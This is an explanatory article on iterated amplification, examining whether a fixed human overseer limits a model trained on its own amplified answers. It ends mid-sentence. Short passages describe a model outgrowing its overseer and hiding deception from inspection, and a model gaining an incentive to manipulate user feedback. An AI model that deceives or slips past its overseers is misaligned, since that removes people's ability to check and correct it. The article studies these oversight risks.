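# Whether an overseer's intelligence limits a model trained on its own amplified outputs

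## Training a model on its own amplified answers

Amplification-based training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model helps produce the answers that its successor learns from. An overseer, usually a person, works with several copies of the current model, and together they give better answers than one copy would alone. Developers then train a new model to give those better answers directly, hand copies of it to the overseer, and repeat. AI safety researchers proposed the idea to train systems for work that nobody can do or check unaided. It raises the question of whether starting from one overseer of ordinary intelligence caps how capable the model can become. A cap would reassure people who fear systems that no one can judge but disappoint those who hope the method will produce systems better than any human.

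Any model needs a training signal, meaning information about which answers are good. A program can supply this for Go by checking who won, and a person can supply it for photographs by labelling them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, such as designing a city's transit system. Waiting ten years to see how the buses run gives very few data points, and training on a quicker measure, such as reported user satisfaction, gives the model an incentive to manipulate what users say. The paper proposes iterated amplification, which other writers call iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). It builds a training signal for hard questions from answers to easier ones.

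### The procedure

The overseer supplies the training signal. It can be a person, a program, a larger model, or any of these helped by copies of the model being trained. Christiano and colleagues write H for the overseer working alone and X for the model being trained. Amplification is the step from X to a team of H and several copies of X working on a question together, which they write as Amplify^H(X).

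Paul Christiano gives an example in *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Someone asks a weak question-answering system whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and it replies that it doesn't know. The overseer then asks the same system easier questions, including how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The answers to the last two are 360 grams and 2 kilograms, so the overseer can report that sugar is about six times more soluble. The system itself has not improved. It already had the facts, and the overseer knew which ones to ask for.

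A team like this is slow, because every hard question takes many calls to the model plus the overseer's time. Distillation addresses this by training a new, faster model to reproduce the team's answers or, in some versions, to give answers the team judges to be good. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describe it as turning a process that calls the model many times into one that calls it once. One round consists of an amplification followed by a distillation.

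Rounds are partly a convenience of description. In the 2018 implementation four processes run side by side:

1. H takes a question Q, thinks of a useful subquestion Q₁, and gets an answer A₁ from a copy of X. After a fixed number k of such steps, H gives a final answer A. The system stores the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict H's part: which subquestion to ask next, and what to conclude from the subanswers.
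3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X learns by ordinary supervised learning to go straight from those questions to those answers, with no subquestions in between.

H′ reduces the work that the overseer, H, has to do. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far less data than learning the whole task. But it has to be trained throughout, because X's subanswers keep changing and H's responses change with them.

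At first, X answers at random. Its subanswers are useless, so H answers only what H can manage alone, and Amplify^H(X) amounts to H. In this phase X is copying an expert. Once X gives simple answers reliably, H can build on them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns from a team that outperforms X. Christiano and colleagues point out that ten copies working together need only do, say, 10% better than one copy for the team's answers to be worth learning from. Each gain in X then improves the team, so the answers X learns from keep getting better. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

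The overseer, H, stays the same in every round. *A guide to iterated amplification and debate* calls the overseer Hannah. The first model imitates Hannah, the second imitates Hannah with the first model to consult, and the third imitates Hannah with the second to consult. Each distillation loses a little skill, and each amplification is supposed to gain back more. The early gains need no new ability in the model. As the post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes it, a first model that imitates a human assistant can do nothing that the human can't, but it runs much faster, and many copies of it can run at once.

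### A worked example: adding a long list

Suppose an overseer can only add two numbers and cut a list in half. In the first round, the overseer answers questions such as 7 + 5 alone, and the model learns to add two numbers. In the second round, the questions have four numbers. The overseer cuts the list into two pairs, has a copy of the model add each pair, and adds the two totals. The new model learns to add four numbers in one step. The third round does the same with eight numbers, and after n rounds the model can add 2ⁿ numbers, or 1,024 after ten rounds.

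In the tenth round, the overseer splits the list once and does one addition, just as in the second. Adding up the same list by hand would take 1,023 additions. The model's share of the work grew because each distillation trained a single model to do what the previous round's team did.

Without training, amplification leaves the model itself unchanged. *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* describes getting GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to sum a list by having one instance take off the first number while another keeps a running total. This works, with some mistakes, but the model can't add any more numbers in a single call than it could before, and a list twice as long takes about twice as many calls.

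The doubling can go wrong in two ways. The first is that errors accumulate. Suppose the first model gets 1% of its two-number sums wrong, and each later distillation adds another 1% chance of error. An answer for four numbers needs two correct subanswers and a correct copy, so the model is right about 97% of the time (0.99³). It is right about 93% of the time for eight numbers (0.99⁷), and about 3 times in 100,000 for 1,024 numbers (0.99¹⁰²³). This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that errors are independent, that they never cancel, and that the model learns wrong answers as readily as right ones. It still shows that the model must be nearly perfect on easy cases before it can succeed on hard ones.

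The other danger is that distillation fails. Evans and colleagues discuss a similar toy case, multiplying large integers by splitting them into smaller products, and note that a small neural network can't learn to multiply them in a single call, even from correct answers. More generally, nothing guarantees that one call can do the work of an exponentially large tree of calls. At some n the list will be too long for any network of fixed size, so the formula 2ⁿ describes what the team could do if each distillation worked.

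### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five algorithmic puzzles. One of them, wildcard search, closely resembles the adding example. The model has a table that gives a value for each string of six binary digits, and it must add up the values of all the strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where an asterisk matches either digit. H fills the first asterisk with 0, then with 1, gets the sum for each new pattern from X, and adds the two sums. A pattern with six asterisks covers 2⁶ = 64 values, but H never adds more than two numbers.

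| Task | What X must answer | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k identical shuffles? | Ask where x is after half the shuffles, then where that item goes after the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through earlier variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the two variables in it, look up the result | 6,000 |
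| Wildcard search | What do all values matching a pattern add up to? | Fill one wildcard each way, add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point of a network to another? | Ask for the first stop on the way, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask the same question from there | 20,000 |

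The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 during training, increasing each time X predicted its training answers with at least 85% accuracy. No human took part; H was a short hand-written program for splitting each problem. When H asked a "primitive" question, such as where one shuffle sends one item, it received the correct answer directly instead of a guess from X. X received the whole problem at once, while H and H′ received only the questions and answers that passed between them. The overseer was therefore less skilled than the model and also had a narrower view of the problem.

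The researchers also trained the same kind of network on the true answers. Amplification nearly matched it on all five tasks, though it used about twice the computation per question and, at worst, modestly more training steps. Its advantage was that it required less from the outside expert. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while Christiano and colleagues report that amplification needed tens of thousands of example decompositions. Their counts per task, in the table's last column, range from 6,000 to 24,000.

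They also plotted accuracy separately for easy and hard questions in permutation powering. H can square or cube a shuffle without X's help, and the team soon got these questions right almost every time, followed by higher powers in order. At every level, X was less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team's accuracy at one level was slightly below X's accuracy at the level beneath, since one hard answer depends on several easier ones. Errors compounded as in the adding example, and here training kept them under control. However, the deepest questions were only a few doublings above what H could do alone.

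The trained X has no tree of subquestions inside it. Training rewards it for its answers regardless of how it reaches them, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it may solve a problem as a whole, by methods unlike the ones H used to break it up. They count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately is often much less efficient. However, an overseer can understand every split without understanding how the trained model reaches its answers.

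The experiment shows that a model can learn from its own amplified answers without training collapsing, and that it can end up answering questions in one step that its overseer could not answer in one step. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the work, gives the aim as matching supervised learning with less information. The experiment was not meant to show a model beating the best available method. All five tasks have known algorithms and checkable answers, which allowed the researchers to measure success but also makes the tasks only loose stand-ins for designing a transit system.

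The biggest caveat, which Christiano and colleagues state themselves, is that a program did the splitting, on problems they knew would split. The results therefore don't show whether people can split up real tasks that matter, or whether a model could learn the untidy splits that people would produce. The training questions also have to include every kind of subquestion that H might ask, or X will have had no practice answering the ones left out. This was easy to arrange in the puzzles, where a subquestion is usually a smaller version of the original question. For a question about transit policy, someone would have to work out the right mixture of training questions.

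The claim that real tasks decompose rests on argument rather than experiment. Christiano and colleagues compare the copies of X to a human organisation, which can often outperform any one member. They note that copies of a model have no office politics and can work one after another when a task won't run in parallel. The comparison makes it plausible that a team would help with many tasks, but it is weak evidence that the help continues at every level of difficulty, which the doubling requires. Evans and colleagues call it a strong assumption that humans can break every level of task into the level below. Writing in July 2019, they knew of no other paper that had implemented the method and no published research that applied it to natural-language tasks. A much later post, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, still describes scalable oversight, the wider problem of supervising models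 more capable than their supervisors, as something people have discussed mostly in theory.

### Other signals from the same loop

In the 2018 experiment, X learned to copy the amplified overseer's answers word for word. The loop can also use other training signals, and how much a model can improve may depend on which one it gets. The amplified overseer can score the model's answers instead of writing its own, and the model then trains to get higher scores. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to work this way, and recursive reward modeling does too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares recursive reward modeling with iterated amplification. A model can also produce many answers, check them itself, and train only on those that pass. The shortest-path program did something like this on a small scale. When it had two candidates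 for the first stop, it queried X for the distances and kept the closer one.

Finally, an automatic check can supply the reward, such as a program that compares a final number with the known solution or runs code against tests. This is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checking program is then the overseer, and the only skill it needs is recognising a correct result. Expert Iteration and AlphaZero, the game-playing methods on which Christiano and colleagues modelled their loop, also have an external objective, because the rules of the game determine who won. With iterated amplification, they tried to make the loop work for tasks that have no such objective.

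## The argument that the overseer limits the model, premise by premise

Iterated amplification brings in no expert besides the overseer, so it is natural to suspect that the overseer's ability is a ceiling. At its strongest, the argument for a ceiling has four premises:

1. Everything that training adds to the model comes from the overseer.
2. An overseer can't give a correct signal on a task beyond its own ability.
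3. A trained model is no better than its training signal.
4. The overseer doesn't improve from one round to the next.

The conclusion is that the model can't surpass the overseer, no matter how many rounds of training it goes through.

### Why the conclusion follows

If neither the overseer nor the model can do a task, the overseer's signal on that task is wrong or missing in the first round. The model ends up no better than that signal and has nothing else to learn from, so it still can't do the task. The second round starts with the same overseer and a model that still fails, so it ends the same way, as does every later round.

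The argument is valid, but it assumes, without stating it as a premise, that the model can't already do the task when training starts. This was true in the 2018 experiment, where X began by answering at random. It is often false for a language model that was trained on a large part of the public internet before any overseer got involved.

All four premises are necessary. The overseer in the earlier example can only add two numbers and cut a list in half. If this overseer gets copies of the latest model to work with, the model can add 1,024 numbers after ten rounds. The premise that the overseer never improves is then false, but the other three can all be true.

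Even if the overseer never gets any help, the model could surpass it. It might learn from another source, such as old account books that list columns of figures with their totals. The overseer might also be able to recognise a correct answer that it couldn't have found. Someone who would struggle to find the factors of 8,633 can confirm with one multiplication that they are 89 and 97. Finally, the model might learn more than the signal contains. Suppose the overseer gets a tenth of its sums wrong through random slips. A model that learns the rule for adding but not the slips will be right more often than the overseer. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization when the supervisor is a weaker model, and Anthropic uses experiments on it as a stand-in for people overseeing models much smarter than themselves.

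### What "the overseer" and "bounded" can mean

Whether the overseer improves depends on who counts as the overseer. H alone stays the same, while the team of H and copies of the model changes every round. A third candidate is the fixed point, the policy amplification would reach if it went on forever. Christiano calls it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and Hubinger describes it as a massive tree of humans who consult each other to answer questions. It is an idealisation that, Hubinger notes, training would reach only with an infinitely large model, infinite data and infinite time.

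"Bounded" is ambiguous too. In the strictest sense, the model doesn't beat the overseer on any task. In a looser sense, it doesn't beat the overseer on average over some set of tasks, but may win on a few of them. The word can also refer to information, meaning that the model knows nothing the overseer doesn't know or couldn't work out.

Combining the meanings gives nine claims. The table applies them to the adding example after ten rounds, assuming that every distillation worked and that the model learned only from the overseer.

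| The overseer is… | Bounded on every task? | Bounded on average? | Bounded in information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H alone | False: H adds 2 numbers at a time, the model 1,024 | False, unless nearly all the questions are two-number sums | True: every total follows from rules that H knows |
| The team in the current round | True if the model only copies the team | True if the model only copies the team | True: the team can work out every total that the model learns |
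| The fixed point | Trivially true: the tree can add any list | Trivially true, for the same reason | Trivially true: H's rules and the list determine every total |

In the first row, the model holds no information that H lacks, yet it can do far more than H. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the limit on information precise, but that limit needn't apply to skill.

H could also add 1,024 numbers alone, by doing 1,023 additions, so the model is only faster at this point. Any claim that the model surpasses H therefore has to include how much time H gets. But after more rounds, the model could add lists that H could not finish in practice. After thirty rounds, the list would have about a billion numbers, and H would need 34 years without a break at one addition per second.

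Average scores depend on the choice of questions. In the earlier calculation with errors, the model was right 99% of the time when adding two numbers and about 97% when adding four. Suppose H never makes a mistake with two numbers but can't add four in the time available. H then has the higher average only if more than about 99% of the questions are two-number sums. A test with almost no four-number sums could therefore make H appear to limit the model, even though the model can do sums that H can't.

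The claim that the team limits X's ability is just the premise that a model is no better than its signal. The 2018 results are consistent with this premise, since X was always less accurate than its team, which Christiano and colleagues attributed to X being trained as an imitator. However, accuracy is an average over many questions, so X could still have correctly answered some questions that the team got wrong.

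Once the new model has joined the team, the team almost by definition never has to do worse than the model, because H can pass along the model's answers unchanged. This is true however capable the model is, so it doesn't limit the model.

The fixed point doesn't limit the model in the adding example either, because splitting can handle a list of any length. It could be a serious limit for tasks that people can't split, where an obstruction might keep amplification from reaching some policies. Hubinger's example is a problem that takes a flash of insight, which trees of humans might not be able to reproduce.

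The information column also depends on the model having learned from no other source. In the salt and sugar example, the question-answering system had solubility figures that the overseer didn't know. A tree of people who have never seen those figures can't recall them, however large the tree is. For a model that has already learned from other sources, the limit on information can therefore fail both for H and for the fixed point.

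### A reassurance and an objection

Some people find the idea of a limit reassuring, because the model would stay within what its overseer can judge, while others object that the method would stop at human level. Christiano gives the reassuring version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He hopes that help from copies of the AI will keep the overseer smarter than the AI throughout training, and that the process will also keep the AI aligned, or trying to do what people want.

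The overseer in this account is the team. Christiano says that if the process continues to superintelligence, copies of the AI do most of the overseeing by the end and the human's role is minimal. The reassurance therefore comes from an unbroken series of overseers connecting the human to the final model, each one trustworthy and smarter than the model it trained. It doesn't depend on the human being able to follow what the final model is doing.

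The objection, by contrast, is about H alone. The reassurance can hold when the objection fails, since a model could surpass every human but still be weaker than the team that trains it, and the team may still be able to judge it. Evidence for one also does little to support the other. For example, a model that scores below its team may still be far above human level.

The overseers' understanding does limit the model if they reject everything they don't understand. In the same interview, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseers can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and risk "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". Refusing keeps the AI within what they can judge, but it also imposes the limit that the objection predicts.

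### Christiano's answer to the objection

In December 2014, years before the 2018 paper, Christiano described an "approval-directed" agent, Arthur, that takes whichever action its human overseer, Hugh, would rate highest after thinking at length. He accepted that the quality of Arthur's decisions can't exceed the lower of their two abilities, because Arthur only takes actions that look good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would choose moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could have found better ones.

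Later that month, he proposed "bootstrapping" as a way around the limit. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, and that agent can then oversee a slightly smarter one. Hugh can consult Arthur while rating Arthur's actions. Hugh also oversees the copy of Arthur that he consults, again with Arthur's help. Arthur isn't much use as an assistant at first, but the pair's ratings improve as Arthur learns. Hugh only has to rate a sample of the actions, because a model can learn from those ratings to predict the rest.

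Christiano concluded that the process could continue until technology, rather than the overseer's capability, set the limit. He rejects only one of the four premises, that the overseer never improves. Arthur can still be no better than the ratings it gets, and the ratings can still be no better than the rater, but the rater has improved.

This defeats the argument for a ceiling at Hugh's level, but it doesn't show that growth will continue. Continued growth depends on how much ability each round gains and loses. Suppose ability can be measured on a single scale, and a team is always 10% better than the model it contains. If distillation loses 5% of the team's ability, each new model is 4.5% better than the last, and ability doubles about every 16 rounds. If distillation loses 10%, each new model is 1% worse than the last.

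Growth can also level off when distillation loses nothing. Suppose the first team is 10% better than its model, the next 5% better and the next 2.5%, with the gain continuing to halve. Every team outperforms its model and every overseer is better than the one before, but no model gets more than about 21% above the starting level because the benefit of teamwork keeps shrinking. Christiano's claim about technology requires that benefit to hold up at every level. In 2014 he offered a procedure for getting it but no proof that it would last.

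### The induction and its gap

The reassurance has the form of a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. It goes like this:

1. At the start, H is ahead of the untrained model.
2. In each round, the new model learns from a team and ends up no better than that team.
3. H then forms a new team with copies of the new model, and this team is better than the new model.
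4. The new team trains the next model, so the overseer stays ahead in every round.

Hubinger discusses a variant with an added safety check, in which a human with access to a previous version of the model inspects the current one for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the training target changes. He says this guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as any target the model learned to imitate. But the model could still become stronger than its targets, he says, for example by finding a much more compact way to do what they do.

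This leaves a gap in step 2. The guarantee compares the overseer with the target, but the reassurance depends on how the overseer compares with the model. If the model may be stronger than the target, it may also be stronger than the overseer, even when the overseer is at least as strong as the target.

In the adding example, the team in the third round adds eight numbers by splitting the list in two. A model trained on the team's totals might learn column addition, which works for lists of any length. The model might then add eighty numbers, though its training target covered only eight. An overseer who can only add eight numbers would have trouble checking the model's answer.

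This is a realistic possibility. Hubinger argues that the method needs significant compression to be competitive, meaning efficient enough that developers could use it without falling behind their rivals. A model that had to repeat every step of its team's work would save very little computation. The compression that would make the method competitive could therefore also let the model surpass its overseer.

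The gap weakens the objection, because it gives the model another way to go beyond H. But it is also a problem for the reassurance, because it appears before the new model can join the team. Someone must first check that the model is trustworthy, and the only overseer available is built from an older model. If H skips the check, the new team may be very capable, but it will depend on an assistant that no stronger overseer has examined.

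More frequent inspections could keep the gap small, provided that training changes the model gradually. A sudden improvement between two inspections would widen it again. Hubinger also warns that an overseer stronger than the model may still miss its deception, since hiding deception might be easier than detecting it. He expects the outcome to depend heavily on the overseer's tools for looking inside the model.

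### An overseer who is smarter but doesn't know enough

Christiano distinguishes between an overseer who is smarter than the agent and one who knows everything the agent knows. His example is an agent that is asked to draw an original picture but alters an existing one instead. The agent only needs to have seen that one picture. The overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure it is original, so it could be much smarter than the agent and still reward plagiarism.

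Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, gives a similar example using Sudoku. A weak agent fills in part of a puzzle, and its answer is good if the rest of the puzzle can still be solved. The agent may have worked out the whole solution before handing over a few squares. A stronger overseer who sees only those squares may have to solve the puzzle again to know whether they are right. In Arbital's terms, the agent may have thoughts while reaching its answer that the overseer never has.

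An agent can also gain knowledge from its training. Over a huge number of examples, it may pick up patterns that help it choose good actions but that nobody has put into words. Christiano points out that the overseer might not find the same patterns even if it were given the same data.

The overseer could give low ratings to anything it doesn't understand until amplification helps it understand more, but Christiano doubts that this would work. Suppose an action has good results for reasons that are very hard to discover. Amplification might not reveal those reasons until the agent is much more capable, and by then the agent could be finding better actions whose reasons are even harder to discover. The overseer would keep improving but would still reject the agent's best ideas. It could instead approve actions because similar ones have worked before, but then the agent may have detected a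 problem that the overseer can't see.

For this reason, Christiano wants the overseer to be better informed than the agent as well as smarter. *Towards formalizing universality* calls the property he wants "ascription universality". Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if the system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Christiano believes that whether iterated amplification produces aligned models depends largely on whether HCH has it.

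The reassurance therefore holds only if the team stays ahead of the model in information as well as in ability. The adding example makes this look easier than it is, because H can learn every relevant fact about a list by splitting it. But with the altered picture, the overseer wouldn't know which of the world's pictures to ask about.

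## Whether the overseer stays fixed: what repeated amplification can and cannot reach

Christiano rejects the fourth premise because the overseer gets a better assistant in every round. But H and the rules for how H and the copies work together never change. Christiano's *Capability amplification* shows that H and these rules determine where repeated amplification leads, so there may still be a ceiling above H's own level.

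### Reachable policies and obstructions

Christiano treats a model as a policy, meaning a rule that gives an output for every input. He writes 𝒜 for the class of policies that developers could run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can do. A⁺ is the policy that results from amplifying A. A ⪰ B means that people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise in practice. A policy C is reachable from A if either of these conditions holds:

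- One amplification is enough, so that A⁺ ⪰ C.
- Some policy B in 𝒜 can serve as a stepping stone, because B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B.

Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅, the policy that does nothing. Amplifying ∅ gives H working alone, as in the first round of the adding example.

An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower set 𝓛 and an upper set 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces anything as good as any policy in 𝓗. If any policy is unreachable from ∅, there must be an obstruction. One such obstruction has ∅ and everything reachable from it in 𝓛, and the rest in 𝓗. If amplifying a member of 𝓛 could match some member of 𝓗, that member of 𝓗 would be reachable and would already be in 𝓛.

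An obstruction can also be a score that amplification can't push past some threshold. Suppose the overseer in the adding example has to lay out the whole list on a desk before splitting it, and the desk has room for only eight numbers. The team then can't split a list of nine, however good its copies are. Here the score is the length of the longest list a policy can add, and the threshold is eight.

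A reachable policy may never be reached in practice. The definition allows a policy in the chain to be worse than the one before it, since each policy only has to be no better than the amplified version of its predecessor. In a comment under the post, Chris_Leong notes that a worse policy may respond better to amplification than a better one. Developers might therefore be able to reach some policies only by first choosing the right worse policy, and he doubts that anyone could work out which one to choose.

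### Where the rounds lead

∅⁺ is a computation that calls only H. ∅⁺⁺ calls both H and ∅⁺, so replacing each call to ∅⁺ with the calls to H that make it up gives a longer computation that calls only H. The same substitution works for every later round.

In the third round of the adding example, H adds two subtotals from copies of the second-round model. Each copy stands in for one addition by H and two answers from the first-round model, and each of those answers stands in for one more addition by H. The eight-number sum is therefore equivalent to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 additions by H.

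Christiano says that, under some technical assumptions, the sequence converges to the fixed point Ω, which is very similar to HCH. No computer could run Ω, but H and the amplification procedure define it completely. If distillation only copies the team, no number of rounds will enable the model to do something Ω can't.

The limit therefore depends on H and the procedure, not on how much H can do alone. Changing the procedure can make a large difference for the same H. Suppose H may ask only one copy one question. H takes the first number off the list, asks the copy to add up the rest, and adds the first number to the copy's answer. Each round lets the model add one more number, so after ten rounds it can add eleven, compared with 1,024 when H can consult two copies.

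Christiano describes several procedures, each more flexible than the one before. In the simplest, one copy writes a hint for another copy, which then answers. In the next, a leader can create other agents and question them. A further version lets those agents create their own agents and put pointers to other agents in their messages, so a short message can refer to an arbitrarily large amount of material. In the last, the agents also share a large memory and can run programs on it, so the leader only needs to know where the question is stored and doesn't have to read it all.

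### An obstruction worked through

Christiano gives one example of a limit that no number of rounds can overcome. Suppose H's brain stores a function f that randomly assigns 0 or 1 to every binary string. The only way to find f's value for a string is to read the string to H at one digit per second and wait for the answer. The amplification procedure lasts N seconds.

Take N = 10, and let 𝓛 contain every policy that could run on a table of f for strings of up to ten digits, with no other information about f. The table has 2,046 entries. The argument then goes as follows:

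1. H can hear at most ten digits before time runs out, so anything H contributes about f is already in the table.
2. If the current model is in 𝓛, anything its copies contribute about f is in the table too.
3. The team can therefore run on the table alone, which means that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 always gives another policy in 𝓛.
4. The values for eleven-digit strings are independent of the values for shorter ones, so the table is no help with them. There are 2,048 such strings, and a policy in 𝓛 can only guess, which gets about half of them right.

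Repeated amplification therefore cannot produce a policy that can give the eleven-digit values, even after a million rounds. Yet H could answer any of those questions alone in eleven seconds. The fixed point can be far more capable than H within the procedure's time limit, but still worse at some tasks than H with slightly more time.

Christiano thinks the importance of such an obstruction depends on what f contains. If f contains only random bits, losing them doesn't matter, because any other random bits would work just as well.

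He thinks the loss is tolerable if f contains facts about what H values. An agent can know that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control, and not be overtaken by competitors without knowing much else about their values. It could learn the rest later by interacting with people. One commenter objects that computers think so fast that an agent with a poor grasp of what people consider terrible could still cause a catastrophe.

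In the worst case, f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. An agent without f might then lose out to one that has it. This is the case in which the overseer would limit what the model can do.

### Whether a group can understand what its members don't

In Christiano's other example, which is closer to real work, H is a person who has one day and has never encountered calculus, and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural approach needs at least one copy of H to understand the theory, but a day may not be long enough to learn it. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who would have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of them understood. Christiano reasons that if nobody can organise copies of H to do this, nobody can design an amplification procedure that does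 it either.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) presents a harder case, and Christiano replies to it point by point. Yudkowsky's agents also run for one day. They start with only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without computing all of them.

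He chose Hessian-free optimization because it has no simple everyday comparison. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he can't think of a similar picture that would explain this method well enough for someone to use it in a design. Even if one existed, he argues, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

Yudkowsky allows for one way the agents could succeed, which is to run a program much more intelligent than any of them. People who can follow simple rules can operate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time and can run any program. But the agents would be like the person in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding a word. Yudkowsky notes that this person couldn't use the system to order the food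 they like. Well-meaning agents likewise couldn't steer a program whose reasoning they don't understand.

This affects the two uses of the overseer argument differently. The agents' ignorance alone gives little support to the objection that the method can't produce superhuman systems, because ignorant agents can carry out intelligent computations. Anyone making that objection would have to show that the agents could never find the right program. The reassurance is weakened more, because it requires an overseer who can judge the model, and here nobody in the team would understand what the team was doing.

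Christiano agrees that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful process, and says that amplification works only if it adds capability without carrying out such a process. He thinks the remaining dispute is about how far thinking can be decomposed, and he proposes to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, but he thought researchers could test tasks that seemed even harder to him, though he wasn't sure Yudkowsky would agree.

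### A Go player that never learns who won

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a neural network that plays Go and chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, then runs the second network for another 200 steps to get a new training target, and so on. By assumption, the original network doesn't keep improving forever. The setup doesn't use the results of games, so training can't correct the network when its evaluation of a move is wrong. Repeating the training only makes the network reach its final evaluation sooner.

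AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano offers as a model for amplification, learns from who wins. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification without such a check works only if the thing being amplified would become very smart when left to run. Christiano largely accepts this and agrees that amplification does no better than to "let the human think for arbitrarily long", but he doesn't consider this a strong objection. He believes that people, even if each has only a short time, will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter.

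The concession is right because a person with unlimited time and paper could play every part in the tree of copies, one after another, and end up with the same answer. But the tree can't always match one person with more time, and on the random function that person beats the whole tree. Ω therefore does at least as well as H does within the time limit, and no better than H would do with unlimited time. The disagreement is about where Ω falls in this range.

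The limit on what repeated amplification can reach could be very high. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, writes under *Capability amplification* that he is fairly optimistic that a human who thinks for a long time could reach what people now call superhuman performance. But he adds that amplification has to reach that performance in a particular structured way, which is a stronger requirement.

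Yudkowsky is less worried about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos than about agents who start afresh every day. As he understands the plan, the agents must be short-lived because training needs many examples, and nobody could collect enough if each one took a person a month. He also understands that the first agents would be less intelligent than an average human. He isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

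Human history doesn't settle the question. Science has gone far beyond what anyone could work out alone, which supports Christiano's view, but the people who write textbooks on relativity have spent years studying it, so their own understanding has grown too.

### Overseers who see only small questions

Christiano has also proposed restricting the overseer further for safety. A person who responds well to almost every message may still do something harmful after reading one very clever, misleading argument. Adding more copies doesn't help, because the same argument would mislead them all. He would instead break tasks into questions too small to contain such an argument. A copy could pass on a long document without reading it, but could look at only a few words at a time.

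Christiano would feel fairly safe if there were about 10⁸ possible questions, and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. If the limit were near 10⁸, someone could record the person's answer to every possible question in a table and use the table in place of the person. The overseer could therefore do only tasks that can be done by consulting this table many times, however many copies of the overseer worked on them.

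Christiano calls this an "impoverished overseer" and asks whether it is still universal, meaning that enough copies of it, organised well, could form an arbitrarily smart group. If people are universal, some set of questions must be enough, because the set could include every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. Whether a small set is enough is an open problem.

Ascription universality, the property Christiano wants HCH to have, is about knowledge rather than intelligence. Its definition represents what a system and a simpler computation believe as two sets of numerical predictions. The system has the property if an outside judge would always trust its predictions over the computation's, even after learning any finite collection of facts about both sets. A group could become arbitrarily smart and still fail this test if the computation had learned something the group couldn't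 find out.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has often commented on Christiano's proposals, uses translation to show what an impoverished overseer loses. A person who has seen many English phrases with their French translations can translate a new sentence but may not be able to explain how. Like the random function f, this skill can be used only by giving the person the whole input, so the group loses it if no copy may read a whole sentence. Christiano accepts this and expects translations to get worse. He says the group might eventually know no French at all and could only suggest consulting a dictionary.

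Dai supposed that H translates better than the best machine translator, and asked how such a group could do at least as well as the machine. The only way he knew was for each copy of H to act as a "human transistor", carrying out one tiny step of the machine translator's program while ignoring everything H knows about the words. This is the Turing machine again, and it works only if someone else has already built a good translator.

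Christiano suggested asking small questions about meaning instead. A copy could say what a phrase might mean, whether it is likely to be an idiom, or which rule of grammar could have produced it, and other copies could combine the answers. This might work, but the model would then have to learn to write down what a sentence means, which might be harder than learning to translate. Christiano also thinks the group could make up for lost skills by learning to use outside sources, including human translators.

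Christiano has some informal evidence that people can split up skills that seem indivisible. In a game inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, two debaters disagree about what a picture shows, and a judge may look at only a single pixel. A debater might say the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend the claim about the ears with a claim about two lines and the angle between them, and so on down to one pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. The game suggests that tiny questions can capture something people see at a glance, although three rounds are very little evidence.

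### Compounding errors and voting

A task that splits perfectly can still fail because of mistakes in the pieces. If a sum takes 1,023 additions and each is right 99% of the time, the total is correct only about 0.003% of the time. One remedy is to have several copies do each addition and take a vote.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, work out how much this helps. Their rule is to keep collecting answers to a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and every wrong vote is for the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

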